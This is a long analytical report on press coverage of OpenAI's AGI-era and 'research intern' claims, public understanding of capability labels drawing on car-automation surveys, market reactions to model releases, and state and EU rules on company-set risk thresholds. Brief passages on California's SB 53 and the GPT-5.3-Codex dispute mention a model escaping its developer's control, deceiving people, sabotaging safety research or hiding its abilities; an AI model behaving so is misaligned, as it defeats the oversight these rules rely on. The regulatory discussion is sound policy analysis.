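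The mistake was easy to make because Bloomberg had described Agents as the third tier "on the way to AGI," which suggests that AGI is at the top. But Eliaçık also listed assessment criteria for every level and described how OpenAI would apply them, using benchmarks, expert reviews, real-world trials and user feedback. Bloomberg had reported none of this, only that OpenAI would collect feedback on the levels themselves. Readers of Eliaçık's version would have thought that OpenAI had a detailed testing program, but the levels had no tests, which was their main weakness.

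TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale* suggested that the levels might become a universal standard for evaluating other companies' models, which would also have required tests. TechRadar guessed that the Level 2 system might be GPT-5, but less than three months later Sam Altman claimed that o1 had reached that level.

Some outlets added nothing to the story. The Edge Singapore republished it in full, and the security site OODA Loop ran Bloomberg Law's opening paragraphs almost word for word. Copying avoids new errors, but it can make a claim look better supported than it is, because someone who saw the levels on five websites had probably read the same spokesperson's account each time.

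The day after Bloomberg's story, Goldman asked in Fortune where AGI was on the scale. It might be Level 5, or Level 4 if an AI helped to cure cancer, or an unannounced Level 6. Superintelligence, which OpenAI had also discussed, wasn't on the list either. Goldman thought the vagueness might be deliberate. Being on the verge of Level 2 showed that OpenAI was not lagging behind, without alarming people by suggesting a sudden leap. The company could still skip a level or two and announce AGI whenever it liked.

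The last suggestion is speculation about motives, but Goldman needed no inside access to write the rest of the article. Goldman compared the levels with OpenAI's charter, OpenAI's description of its corporate structure, and DeepMind's paper, all of which are public. Any of the reporters who repeated the list could have made the same comparison.

### Ten reports from September 2026

The table below compares six reports of Brockman's "AGI era" remark with four of the research intern announcement. These ten reports are examples, not a representative sample. All are in English, most come from technology outlets, and none comes from a news agency or national newspaper. A report counts as examining the evidence only if the writer considered whether the evidence supported the claim. Repeating OpenAI's figures or adding a general caution does not count.

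| Report | Claim | Headline attributes the claim? | Definition given? | Independent expert quoted? | Evidence examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | AGI era | Yes, to OpenAI | No | No | No |
| The Next Web | AGI era | Yes, to Brockman | Yes | No | No |
| Android Authority | AGI era | Yes, to a founder | No | No | No |
| TechRepublic | AGI era | Yes, to Brockman | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gizmodo | AGI era | Yes, to OpenAI | No | No | No |
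| Information Age | AGI era | Yes, to OpenAI | Yes | Yes, two | Yes |
| Engadget | Research intern | Yes, to OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| TechRadar | Research intern | Yes, to OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| Jungco | Research intern | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gear Live | Research intern | Yes, to OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |

Nine of the ten headlines attributed the claim to someone. The exception was Jungco's "OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here," though the article explained better than most why OpenAI's numbers don't measure productivity. Headlines outside those ten also stated the claim as fact. One was Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which relayed the company's figures. Another was Küstür (2026), *OpenAI yapay zekâ araştırma stajyerini geliştirdi* ("OpenAI has developed its AI research intern"), on the Turkish site Teknoblog.

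Reporters differed over whether to attribute the claim of an AGI era to OpenAI or to Brockman. Android Authority was the most precise, reporting that Brockman thought AGI had arrived but had not declared it on OpenAI's behalf. Axios attributed his closing words to OpenAI in its headline, but made clear in the text that he was giving a personal view. Ynetnews' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, says it may have reached human-level AI* attributed the view to the company in its headline and summary, and to Brockman only further down.

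All four reports on the intern defined the term, but only three of the six on AGI did. This is probably because OpenAI's intern announcement included a definition that reporters could copy, while for AGI they had to choose one. The Next Web used OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans," TechRepublic used the charter's wording about economically valuable work, and Information Age gave both. Axios did not define AGI, though it reported that Brockman was leaving users to decide whether Astra met "that definition."

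Definitions of AGI varied widely even within Fortune. In December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 models, the magazine described AGI as AI that performs at least as well as humans "at certain tasks," a standard that pocket calculators meet for arithmetic (Fortune, 2024). In September 2026, Forlini wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that could do "all" economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people, but only at "most" such work. Astra would easily be AGI under Fortune's 2024 definition, but almost certainly not under the one Forlini gave in 2026.

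Only Information Age quoted independent experts, Toby Walsh and Rebecca Johnson, who both doubted the claim. It published four days after the launch, so it had more time than most. But reporters can find an expert's opinion quickly. Fortune's report on o3 included a clear "no" from François Chollet, who had created the benchmark that had prompted the excitement. Chollet had posted that answer on X, explaining that o3 still failed at a fair number of simple tasks.

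### Checking a claim without inside access

Four of the ten reports examined the evidence, all using public information. TechRepublic noticed a missing benchmark, for example, and Jungco worked out what an agent-workday measures. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) proposed a better test of whether AI was speeding up research, based on whether OpenAI released better models faster than before. This test would be slower and less exact than an audit, since release dates also depend on safety work and marketing, but readers could do it themselves.

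Reports outside the table checked the claims in other ways. TechSpot cited results that fit poorly with the claim of an AGI era, including a score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, warned on launch day that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score could not be straightforwardly compared with other models' scores because the harnesses could differ. Forlini covered the launch the same day and compared the scores without this warning.

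Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, separated three claims that people often confuse. The first is that a model has contributed to AI development, for example by writing a useful training script. The second, stronger claim is that this contribution makes the next round of development more effective. The third and strongest is that the process can continue without people directing it. OpenAI's intern announcement supported the first claim well, but a reader who saw "self-improving AI" in a headline might have assumed the third.

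The Next Web examined Brockman's reassurance that the US government had looked at Astra and had not asked for changes. An executive order from June let developers show agencies a model for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary and the order gave agencies no power to withhold approval, so their lack of objections meant less than it seemed to. The reporting was useful, although it did not address whether Astra was AGI.

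News reports can be skeptical of a company's claim without checking it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* mocked the announcement and connected it to the company's planned IPO, but did not test Astra's abilities against any definition of AGI. It also suggested that Altman had dismissed AGI as "not a super useful term" earlier in the year because OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' progress. That explanation fits the facts poorly, because Altman said this in 2025 when asked about OpenAI's own GPT-5.

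### How details changed in 2026

Reporters made some of the same kinds of mistakes in 2026 as in 2024. Kahn's Fortune article opened by stating that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each day its researchers worked. But OpenAI's figure measured how long the agents ran, as Kahn's quotation from the company a few paragraphs later suggests. Kahn also wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting, but OpenAI had reported this of only one team.

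Omitting words can also make a cautious statement sound confident. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quoted OpenAI as writing that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and then, after an ellipsis, that "agentic tools are meaningfully accelerating research progress." The ellipsis replaced OpenAI's warning about the overall pace of progress and its description of the acceleration as an internal impression.

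TechRadar also understated the intern's work by calling its tasks "menial," when they would take a skilled researcher a few days. It overstated OpenAI's later goal by expecting a "publicly available" automated researcher in March 2028. OpenAI aims to create one by then, without promising to release it.

Reporters also relied on each other for quotations. In VentureBeat, Franzen paraphrased part of Brockman's argument about connectors and quoted only the end of the sentence. TechRepublic, citing VentureBeat, put the paraphrase inside the quotation marks too. This barely changed the meaning, but it attributed a journalist's words to Brockman.

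None of these errors shows that a reporter wanted to help or hurt OpenAI. TechRadar made the intern sound both better and worse than it was. But the errors in Kahn's article and the shortened quotation made the evidence for faster research look stronger, and both appeared in reports that carefully attributed the main claim.

### Briefings, unreleased systems and deadlines

Companies often brief reporters under embargo, giving them information early if they agree not to publish it before a set time. Brockman spoke at a closed briefing, and Franzen had OpenAI's launch materials in advance. Franzen's article appeared at exactly 11 a.m. Pacific time, which is consistent with an embargo but doesn't prove one. Stratechery recorded its interview with Brockman before the launch and published it the day after.

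Early access gives reporters time to read and ask questions. But if the terms forbid them to share the materials, they can't ask an outside expert about a benchmark result until the story is out. The company also decides whom to invite, so a reporter who expects to need another invitation may hesitate to write a harsh story. Franzen's warning about the benchmark shows that reporters with early access can still scrutinize a company's claims.

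Reporters also often have no system to test. The July 2024 demonstration of human-like reasoning took place at a staff meeting. For Astra, OpenAI gave reporters a video of someone controlling a computer by voice, which Forlini described as "seamless, albeit staged." Most paying customers had to wait for access. The intern was even harder to examine because the name referred to what OpenAI's agents could do inside the company. A reporter could have tried Codex, but not on OpenAI's research tasks, code and computers.

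Reporting quickly causes simpler problems. Axios labeled its Astra report a developing story. Franzen wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 "DBUs," apparently a mishearing of "GPUs." Franzen and Forlini gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while TechRepublic reported 99.9% the next day. OpenAI changed several of its published metrics after the launch, which probably explains the difference.

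The intern announcement came out on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, when fewer reporters and experts were working. Ammon News, a Jordanian site, republished Engadget's short report with Ammon's name at the start of the text. Republishing lets a small newsroom cover a story with few resources, but it also meant that nobody at Ammon had to decide whether the claim was true.

Deadlines don't fully explain the lack of scrutiny. Goldman and Gear Live each took about a day, and Franzen included a useful caveat within hours. Slower formats do allow more scrutiny. Musser's interviews with early AGI researchers, which Scientific American published later in September, would have been hard to arrange on launch day.

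### Is attribution enough?

The usual defense of reporting such claims is that they are news whether or not they are true. When the president of a leading AI company tells reporters that AGI has arrived, the public has an interest in knowing that he said it. A reporter who waited for experts to agree on a definition would never publish it. Attributing the claim lets readers know whose opinion it is and judge it accordingly.

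Journalists also argue that a company's self-interest is a poor reason to ignore what it says. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose acknowledged in March 2025 that AI executives might profit from exaggerating how close AGI was, but pointed out that independent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were saying similar things. This is a good argument for covering the subject seriously, but it is less useful for judging a particular milestone claim, because an expert who expects AGI soon may still think that Astra isn't AGI.

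Attribution also protects the reporter more than the reader. If an invented company called Larkfield makes the claim, the headline "Larkfield says its AI does the work of a junior accountant" is accurate even if the claim is false. The reader still needs to know what Larkfield means by the work of a junior accountant and who checked the claim.

In 2022, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later argued that AGI is not a milestone, gave reporters a checklist of 18 common pitfalls based on more than 50 news articles about AI. The pitfalls included repeating a company's promotional terms, treating its spokespeople and researchers as neutral sources, and failing to discuss a system's limitations. By that standard, reporters need to explain "research intern" every time they use it, because the term is OpenAI's and comparing the system with a person is part of the claim.

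Journalists relied on companies for AI coverage long before these stories. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, they found that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. That was four years before ChatGPT, when far fewer reporters specialized in AI, so the percentages may be quite different now. Still, nine of the ten reports in the table quoted no independent expert, which suggests that at least some of this reliance persists in coverage of company announcements.

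Reporters can improve attribution in very few words. Kahn wrote that OpenAI had reached its intern goal "according to its own metrics," which told readers who had done the measuring. Gear Live objected in one sentence that OpenAI had graded its own work. Reporters can include details like these without an expert, a test or a later deadline.

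## Do stage names change what people and markets believe?

A label may sway readers even when they know it comes from the company. The best evidence comes from cars, where researchers have tested how the names of driver assistance systems affect what people think the systems can do.

### What drivers thought "Autopilot" allowed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group supported by auto insurers, studied the names of five SAE Level 2 systems then on the market, all of which required the driver to keep paying attention. It used a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018 (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers asked each driver about two of the names, chosen at random. They did not mention the carmakers or explain what the systems did (IIHS, 2019, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*).

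The table shows the percentage of drivers who considered each behavior safe while the system was on. About 800 people answered for each name. The figures come from slides by Teoh (2019), in *Driving Automation Research Program*.

| Behavior | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
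| Hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Talking on a cellphone | 34% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

"Autopilot" had the highest figure for every behavior in the survey. The name has also brought Tesla legal trouble. The names also led people to underestimate one system. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel, but far fewer people thought they could let go with it than with Autopilot.

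Because interviewers assigned the names at random, the names almost certainly caused the differences. But Autopilot was already famous, so some people were probably remembering news about Tesla instead of working out what the name meant. Tesla objected that the survey didn't represent its owners or people who had used the system. That limits what the survey can show about behavior on the road, but it is still good evidence about first impressions, which are all most people have of an AI company's levels.

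*What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the US motoring organization AAA, found that 40% of drivers expected that systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist could drive the car by themselves. AAA polled 1,003 adults, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*.

### Does accurate information undo the effect?

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment with 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. All drove the same Cadillac, with its logos covered. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasized what the system could do, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasized its limits. Neither set of materials contained anything false or left out important safety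 information.

After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, but people could still overestimate the system. The AutonoDrive group was more confident than the other group that it would avoid a crash in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a car moving into their lane, although it was not designed to avoid collisions. On the road, the AutonoDrive group had their hands away from the wheel for 88% of the time analyzed, compared with 77% for the other group. The car allowed hands-free driving, so this shows confidence rather than misuse.

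A drive of about 31 miles did little to correct them. Afterward the groups differed significantly in only three of the eight situations, mainly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident, while the AutonoDrive group's answers hadn't changed significantly. An uneventful highway trip gives a driver few chances to discover what a system can't do, and someone who tries an AI agent on a few easy tasks may have the same problem.

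The evidence on safety is weaker. When the system suddenly handed back control, 23% of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, against 6% of the DriveAssist group. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary lists this among its key findings, but the main test, which used a four-second cutoff, showed no significant difference.

The experiment changed the style of marketing along with the name. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice, and the driver smiled with her hands behind her head. This makes the experiment less useful for judging the effect of names alone, but more like a real milestone claim, which usually comes with a demonstration and enthusiastic comments from an executive.

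Another experiment suggests that some labels have little effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025), 478 people read a text about either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The label made no significant difference to their confidence in using the AI, whom they blamed when things went wrong, or their overall acceptance of it. People who read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to think it cared about their well-being, but their text had mentioned that such AI should care about ethical norms. "Autopilot" probably has a stronger effect because it implies a specific ability, as "research intern" does.

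### Do people understand numbered levels?

*Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, reports the closest available test of a level roadmap. In July 2018 the researchers surveyed 292 people, giving some the SAE names and definitions and others a plainer set. For each of six kinds of automation, participants chose which of four jobs they would still have to do: using the pedals, steering, watching the road and responding in an emergency. They got a point for each job they classified correctly.

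The average score was 2.77 out of 4. Random guessing would average 2, so people had learned a little from the definitions. They did best at the ends of the scale, where either the human or the car does nearly everything. The plainer wording significantly improved scores at two levels and worsened them at two others. For a car that drives itself only in certain conditions, the best of the plainer names, "Conditional Self-Driving," scored 1.62, which is lower than random guessing would average.

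These people were over 60 on average and had responded to notices on university websites, so the public might do better or worse. But they had the definitions in front of them, and people who read "Level 3" in a headline usually don't.

Consumers also blur important differences between levels of driving automation. In a 2022 J.D. Power survey, they used the same three terms for Levels 2 and 3, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (2022). Of the two, only Level 2 requires the driver to supervise constantly.

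Seppelt and colleagues suggested replacing the six levels with two words for consumers, "driving" and "riding." Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute chose three roles, which Shi explains in *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*: a person is a driver at Levels 1 and 2; a user at Level 3, who must be ready to take over; and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The institute kept the technical scale for experts and, for the public, used names that describe what a person has to do.

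### What carries over to AI models

The studies of cars make it likely that names such as "Agents" and "research intern" raise expectations, even when the company also publishes accurate details. They also suggest that people will find the middle of a scale hardest to understand. This is a problem for OpenAI, whose claims since 2024 have mostly been about the middle three of its five levels.

The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over from driving to AI models. A driver may act on a mistaken belief within seconds, whereas someone who asks an AI model for a report can usually read it before relying on it. OpenAI's levels also don't assign responsibilities to anyone, so a customer can't tell from a system's Level 3 label whether to check its work.

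The biggest difference is that researchers can mark a driver's answers right or wrong, but can't do the same for answers about "AGI," because the term has no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model. Other researchers largely agreed about what the model had done, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence. A survey can therefore measure how many people believe AGI has arrived, but not how many are mistaken.

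### What the public knows about AI terms

No published study seems to have measured how seeing an AI company's level roadmap, or a claim that AGI has arrived, affects people's trust, fear or support for regulation. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly measure how familiar people are with AI.

Polls suggest that technical terms mean little to many people. YouGov (2026) found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model," while 48% were unsure. Even among daily AI users, only 41% knew. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 and found that knowledge of AI was "broad, but not deep." Most claimed at least a basic understanding, but 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all.

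People also picture different things when they hear "AI." Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). Chatbots were the most common first association, but 8% of adults thought first of robots and science fiction. Two people who read that a company has reached Level 3 could have very different ideas of what came before it.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study, tried to focus people on AI that already existed, but warns that those who worried about AI making decisions may still have been imagining a more autonomous general intelligence. If so, a term like "AGI era" could change support for regulation in polls by changing what people picture, even if their views on any particular system stay the same. The study recommends experiments that give people different definitions of AI, and these could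 easily include companies' levels.

### Alibaba's share price

Alibaba's shares rose 9.2% in Hong Kong on September 24, 2025, the day Eddie Wu presented the company's three stages. *Alibaba's Stock Jumps After Chinese Tech Titan Shares AI Advances* (Chen, 2025) reports that they closed at HK$174 and had doubled in value since the start of the year. In New York, they closed 8.2% higher.

The rise in Alibaba's share price is very weak evidence about the roadmap's effect because investors learned so much else that day. Li (2025), in *Alibaba Stock Surges Over 8% on Spending Boost*, reports that Wu planned to spend more on AI infrastructure than Alibaba had committed in February. The company also announced a partnership with Nvidia, a new flagship model and its first data centers in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. The analysts Li quoted talked about spending, cloud revenue and customer demand,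 not stages.

The roadmap may still have helped by making the spending sound sensible. A day when Wu presented the stages without other major news would be a much better test. His November speech linking the second stage to AGI might qualify, if Alibaba announced little else around then. Researchers could compare Alibaba's shares with those of similar companies that day, but one speech wouldn't be conclusive.

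OpenAI's claims are no easier to study. The company had no publicly traded shares when it announced its research intern, and the announcement came on a Sunday, with US markets closed until Tuesday. Anyone looking for an effect on the shares of partners such as Microsoft would also have to separate it from the effect of Astra, which had come out the previous Thursday.

### Bond yields around model releases

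An event study looks for a pattern across many announcements, so unrelated news tends to average out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to US government bonds. The yield on a long-term government bond, roughly the interest rate an investor earns, reflects beliefs about the future of the whole economy, while share prices depend partly on particular companies' profits.

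In standard models, people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so either expectation should raise interest rates. If model releases convinced investors that either outcome was more likely, bond yields should rise.

The July 2026 revision of the paper covers 30 release dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Average bond yields fell instead of rising, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They examined two periods around each release and corrected for having tested many bonds. In the table, a low number means chance is a less likely explanation.

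| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 after which forecasters expected AGI sooner | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 after which forecasters expected AGI later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The forecasts came from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The split between good and bad news about AI progress makes a real effect more believable, but a second test, which made fewer assumptions about when companies release models, gave weaker results. Yields also usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. This might be because some outsiders get early access to models, but other news might also explain it. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But the fall did not depend on any single release.

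The results depend heavily on which releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. With these models included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Björkegren also calculated that the original results for 2023 and 2024 implied that AI releases had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 4.25%, which is a suspiciously large effect for a series of product launches.

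Economists also disagree about what a fall would mean. In the simplest model, it implies that investors expected slower consumption growth or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction were less likely. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a newsletter article with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, thetwocents doubts that this fully explains a fall. Kung's research suggests that good news about AI could improve the government's expected finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is slight evidence against that explanation.

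Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, mostly moved no more around releases than around random dates. This makes it a little less likely that Alibaba's shares jumped because of general optimism about AI's future.

None of this research tests stage names, because it measures reactions to model releases. Reactions to a name and to a release are hard to separate. For example, Sam Altman twice placed o1 at Level 2 in 2024, both times within 15 trading days of the model's release. If investors had reacted to the words "Level 2," the study would have counted that as a reaction to the model's release.

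### A simple experiment

Researchers could test the effect of a level label with about 800 people. Everyone would read that a company has released a program that uses a computer's mouse and keyboard to carry out tasks. Half, chosen at random, would also read that the company calls it "Level 3: Agents" on a five-level scale that ends with AI able to do the work of an organization. Everyone would then see some typical tasks from a benchmark and guess how many out of 100 such tasks the program can complete.

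The model behind OpenAI's Operator, which Altman called the beginning of Level 3, scored 38.1% on OSWorld, so the correct answer for that system would be about 38. If people guessed 45 on average without the label and 60 with it, the label would have made their guesses less accurate. If the averages were 20 and 35, it would have made them more accurate. With 400 people in each group, the experiment would probably detect a five-point difference, assuming guesses typically vary by about 25 points.

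The description should leave out the company's name, so that people don't respond to its reputation, as they may have done with Autopilot. The question should be about completed tasks, not the meaning of "Level 3." *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (Streetsblog USA, 2021) criticized a survey that asked people what a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" was and then marked their answers against SAE's levels. It called this a nonsense question, because the survey's designers had misunderstood SAE's terminology.

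A label that makes every system sound better would seem informative if people's guesses started too low. To test for this, the researchers could add a weaker program that the company places at Level 2. If the labels inform people, the gap between their guesses for the two programs should move closer to the real gap, whereas labels that only promote the company should raise both guesses by about the same amount.

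## How have regulators and courts treated company-defined levels?

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules under which AI developers set their own risk thresholds and must then follow them. Regulators have also used older laws against deception to punish companies that overstate what their AI can do. The new rules cover safety thresholds, not capability stages like OpenAI's five levels, so anyone challenging a claim about AGI in court would probably have to use the older laws.

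### Laws that enforce a company's own thresholds

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses the thresholds.

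The state defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

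OpenAI's own definition of severe harm sets a much higher bar than California law, with a financial threshold in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI cyberattack that did $5 billion in damage could be catastrophic under the law but fall far short of OpenAI's definition. Companies don't need approval before using a framework, so a mismatch like this could last until the state's attorney general challenged it.

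Outsiders get some information to check a company's ratings. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations. This may be the most useful check, because those employees can see the test results.

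Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A company at the revenue threshold for the strictest duties takes in that much in about 18 hours. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it lets developers define their own thresholds, but it adds a dedicated, developer-funded office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

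The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting expected about 5 to 15.

The code sets stricter requirements for how companies define their levels. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must usually create risk tiers for each major risk. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what models can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, either as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and explain its assumptions.

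That estimate resembles a dated goal, but it concerns danger and goes to a regulator. A company that tells investors it will have an automated researcher by 2028 might have to explain to the EU's AI Office why it expects its models to reach the next tier for loss of control much later. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, so it can compare the two timelines, which the public may not be able to do.

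CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies still decide how much risk is acceptable. It says that fixing the tiers in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, which slightly overstates the constraint because the code lets companies update their frameworks. Each update must have a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. SB 53 similarly requires a company to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Companies have no such duty when they change what they mean by "AGI" or "research intern."

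| Rule | Who sets the thresholds? | Who can check? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code of practice | The developer, in measurable terms | The AI Office | None for breaking the code itself, but fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

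The EU's approach depends on having enough experts to read what the companies send. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

### Who decided that Astra was "Critical"?

OpenAI wrote the threshold, which concerns hacking well-defended systems with little human help. It also tested GPT-6 Astra and announced the result. Its notice of August 7 cited expert assessments as well as internal tests, but OpenAI drew the conclusion itself. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

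The US government reviewed Astra first, but only with OpenAI's consent, because the June executive order made such reviews voluntary. According to The Next Web, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the order covers. The government can therefore categorize a model for itself, but the public cannot compare its method with OpenAI's.

The European Commission gained the power to evaluate models on August 2, a month before Astra's release. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, if the developer's documents are insufficient or if a scientific panel issues an alert. These powers apply once a model is on the market. A company that has signed the code of practice must prepare a report justifying the risks before release, but it does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. The Next Web concluded that nobody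 had cleared Astra in either jurisdiction and that OpenAI's own classification was the binding one.

OpenAI's levels can fairly be called binding, at least in California, where the company must comply with its own framework. When it rated Astra "Critical," the safeguards it had promised for that level became a legal duty. A "High" rating would have carried lighter duties. The law therefore gives companies a reason to rate their models low, or to write thresholds that models rarely reach. OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating anyway, but regulators cannot count on every company to do the same.

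A regulator that suspected a company of rating its own system too low would need evidence held by the company. In the United States, agencies may learn something from a voluntary review, but a developer that expected an unfavorable result could skip it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over an earlier OpenAI model shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule that the company wrote. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without all the safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

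The Midas Project said the missing safeguards were those against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy.

OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report. That report came out with the model, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

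Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it had to show that the model lacked autonomy. The company relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the allegation, often described as a complaint under that law, was not a lawsuit. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project's case is fairly strong on timing, since a company shouldn't explain its safety rules for the first time when it releases the model they apply to. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on what the framework meant and what the model could do.

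Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. That flexibility also makes violations harder to prove, because the company can write a plan that is very open to interpretation.

### What SB 53 forbids companies to say

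SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Lawmakers amended the bill to add this exception, and New York's law contains the same one.

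The ban would apply if Larkfield, the invented accounting company, became a large AI developer and announced that its new model was below its cyberattack threshold after its own tests had shown the opposite. It would probably not apply if the tests had been inconclusive and the company had reasonably read them as reassuring. For the same reason, OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" of its compliance over GPT-5.3-Codex would be hard to challenge unless evidence emerged that its staff had privately read the framework differently.

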